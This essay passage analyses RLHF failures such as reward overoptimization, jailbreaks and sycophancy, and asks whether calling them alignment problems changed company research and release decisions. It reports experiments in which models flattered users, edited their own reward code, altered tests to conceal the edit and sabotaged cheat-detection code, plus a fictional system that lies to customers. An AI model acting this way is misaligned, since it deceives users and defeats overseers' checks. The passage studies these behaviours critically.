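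Without Anthropic's data, other people would probably have published human preference data eventually. In early 2023, about a year after Anthropic's release, Stanford researchers assembled a large set of preferences from Reddit votes. That April, the OpenAssistant project released conversations that more than 13,000 volunteers had written and rated. But OpenAssistant was copying the InstructGPT recipe, so without safety researchers it might have started later too. Meta kept its own comparisons private, which suggests that a capability-driven company would do so by default, since comparisons are expensive to collect and competitors could use them immediately.

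### What companies keep to themselves

Commercial interests also limit what safety researchers at companies can publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited reporting that the company was withholding work for competitive reasons. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld details of the model's training, citing both competition and safety.

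Developers can have real safety reasons for not publishing research, particularly on jailbreaks. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished because attackers could learn from it which defences to expect. A laboratory that cares about misuse may therefore publish less about jailbreaks than a university would. Outsiders could still learn about the attacks because users were posting them.

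Capability-driven developers do sometimes publish their failures. Google and Salesforce published their disappointing results with automatic scores in 2016 and 2017, and DeepSeek's first R1 paper had a section on methods that hadn't worked. Researchers like to publish, and a company may let them so that it can recruit more. Such papers mostly concern technical failures in training, though. A company risks more by admitting that its product flatters customers, because the admission could be used in a lawsuit.

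OpenAI published two accounts of its sycophantic update, but millions of people had already seen the problem, so the company had little to gain by staying silent. The previous version's milder flattery had attracted less attention, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of it. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies hold the conversation logs needed to find such harms but have the weakest incentive to study them in public. The same problem affects the companies' safety teams, which need permission to publish.

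On this evidence, I think overoptimization would have reached the literature without safety researchers, and jailbreaks would have become public whatever companies did. I am less sure about sycophancy. Academics had shown that ChatGPT abandoned correct answers, but they couldn't have examined a company's private reward model the way Sharma's team examined the one behind Claude 2.

### One fault, two descriptions

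In 2016 Google's translation engineers described a gap between their system's score and the quality of its translations as a possible fault in the metric, whereas Gao and colleagues discussed how a similar gap might relate to dangerous misalignment in later systems. The engineers had to deliver a translator and had nothing to gain from speculating about future systems.

Moonshot saw praise for the user as a trick for winning over an AI judge, while in 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied flattery as a possible first step toward worse behavior. They trained a model on a series of tasks with flaws it could exploit, beginning with one that rewarded agreement with a user's politics. Later tasks rewarded it for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Then they gave it a task it had never seen, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

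The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 attempts. The tasks were artificial and the rate was tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a real product would behave this way. But it tested whether a model that learns to flatter will later tamper with its reward, a question Moonshot had no reason to ask. Delaney and colleagues mention the experiment in their discussion of power-seeking, a separate topic from the excessive praise a product engineer would complain about.

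Cheating on programming tests led to a similar experiment. A product team wants its coding assistant to stop faking results, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught a model about possible cheats and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and became more willing to cooperate with malicious users. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks alone.

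They also found an odd remedy. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. They attributed this to the model no longer associating cheating with being the sort of system that does harm. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude. This is the clearest case I know of where seeing a fault as an alignment problem changed how a company trains its products. A team that saw only a faulty coding assistant would have tightened the tests and had no reason to look for sabotage.

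The engineering view can also lead to deeper work. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal, with no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. The following year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe to add. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ should have the form

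$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any fixed score for each state. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, riding 5 metres closer earns 5 points and riding back loses 5. A full circle earns nothing, so the bicycle has no reason to ride in one.

Russell later became a leading voice on the risks of AI, but this paper was about making learning faster without spoiling the result. It gave a general theorem, though a fix for the one bicycle problem would have been enough. The theorem doesn't fix RLHF. It guarantees that a bonus won't distort a goal the designer has already written down correctly, and people use reward models because they can't write the goal down.

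### A history in which nobody worried

A speculative essay from 2025 describes what might have happened if nobody had taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously. In this scenario, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic never exist, and cloud companies quietly introduce language models in 2021 as another service. These companies see little point in paying for human preference data because their compliance departments can add a list of banned words.

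Failures then appear as operational problems. In one case, a telephone company rewards a customer-service system for closing complaints quickly, and the system learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises and its suppliers add monitoring software. Someone later publishes a list of such incidents, and developers treat them as faults to patch. Academics find that training on human preferences reduces complaints but makes staff less watchful. Vendors sell the result as "variance control". A few laboratories start researching how to make objectives more robust because failures are costing them money.

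The essay is fiction, and its author acknowledges that none of it is evidence. It still draws a useful distinction between finding the failures and connecting them. Its characters find most of the failures and lack only the idea that these might have a common cause that gets more dangerous as systems improve. Moonshot and Alibaba have written about reward hacking in a similar way. One reader thought the real world would have looked much the same without the best-known people who warned about AI, perhaps six months to a year behind and with less work on alignment, but neither this version nor the essay's can be tested.

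I find the story least convincing where almost everyone misses the pattern. Economists have known since the 1970s that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once officials use it as a target, an idea they call Goodhart's law. Somebody would surely have noticed that the telephone company's system was an example. I find it easier to believe that this person would have had little influence over training budgets.

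### When the label misleads

Goodhart's law also supports an objection to the safety researchers. If economists, managers and reinforcement-learning engineers already knew that people and programs exploit bad measures, calling overoptimization an alignment problem may give safety research credit for an old idea. This is a fair complaint about credit, and Gao and colleagues named Goodhart's law themselves. But their measurements were new, and a developer couldn't have worked out from the law alone how hard to optimize against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

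A second objection is that a company could improve its chatbot, call the improvement alignment and claim to be reducing the risk of disaster. Christiano warned about this in his defence of RLHF. He rejected the "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wanted each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. He was keener on problems where a model seems to have information that its answers don't reflect, or where its supervisors can't judge its answers.

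*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper whose co-authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, compares models' safety scores with a single capabilities score built from their results on ordinary tests. It reports that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A developer can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a more capable model, and then present the rise as progress on safety.

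By this test, some failures of RLHF are largely separate from a lack of ability. Scores on benchmarks of general alignment and truthfulness tracked ability closely, as did scores on those using a fixed set of hostile inputs. The correlation was fairly weak where attackers could adapt, and negative for sycophancy, where more capable models tended to do worse. Companies can't expect these last two problems to disappear as their products improve, which is a good reason to have somebody working on them. Sycophancy also meets Christiano's standard, because ChatGPT gave in to wrong answers even on problems it could reliably solve, so it was evidently failing to use an ability it had.

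Strauss and colleagues make the opposite objection. They think ideas about existential risk have encouraged researchers to look for danger inside the model and neglect what happens when people use it. Only four papers in their collection dealt with moderation and filtering, and none dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this view. The harm depended on users' circumstances and on what OpenAI chose to measure, as well as on the model, so a researcher who tested only the model would have missed much of it.

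Their data can't show that ideas about existential risk are the cause. The companies also had commercial reasons to avoid studying addiction, and Strauss and colleagues name both causes. The universities in their sample, which didn't sell chatbots, devoted about the same tiny share of their papers to sycophancy, persuasion and related behaviour, probably partly because they lacked access to conversation logs.

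### Did the label change any decisions?

Safety teams made sycophancy something that companies could test and report. By May 2025 Anthropic was covering it in the alignment section of its reports on new models. That summer Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in what they called an alignment evaluation, and Anthropic reported that every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree. Rivals don't usually let each other look for faults and publish the results. A shared belief that the faults mattered beyond their current products may have helped them agree, but the tests also came a few months after the GPT-4o withdrawal had made sycophancy embarrassing.

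The evidence on release decisions is thinner. OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to hold back a model, but only after its users had complained. xAI released Grok 4.1 even though it had measured a rise in sycophancy. No published study separates the effect of calling something an alignment problem from the effects of bad publicity, regulation or a company's staff. The companies that use the term most also employ the most safety researchers, so comparing them with DeepSeek or xAI can't separate the effect of the term from the effect of the researchers. Records of how many releases a poor sycophancy score has delayed, and of the reasons managers gave at the time, would help, but companies rarely publish them.
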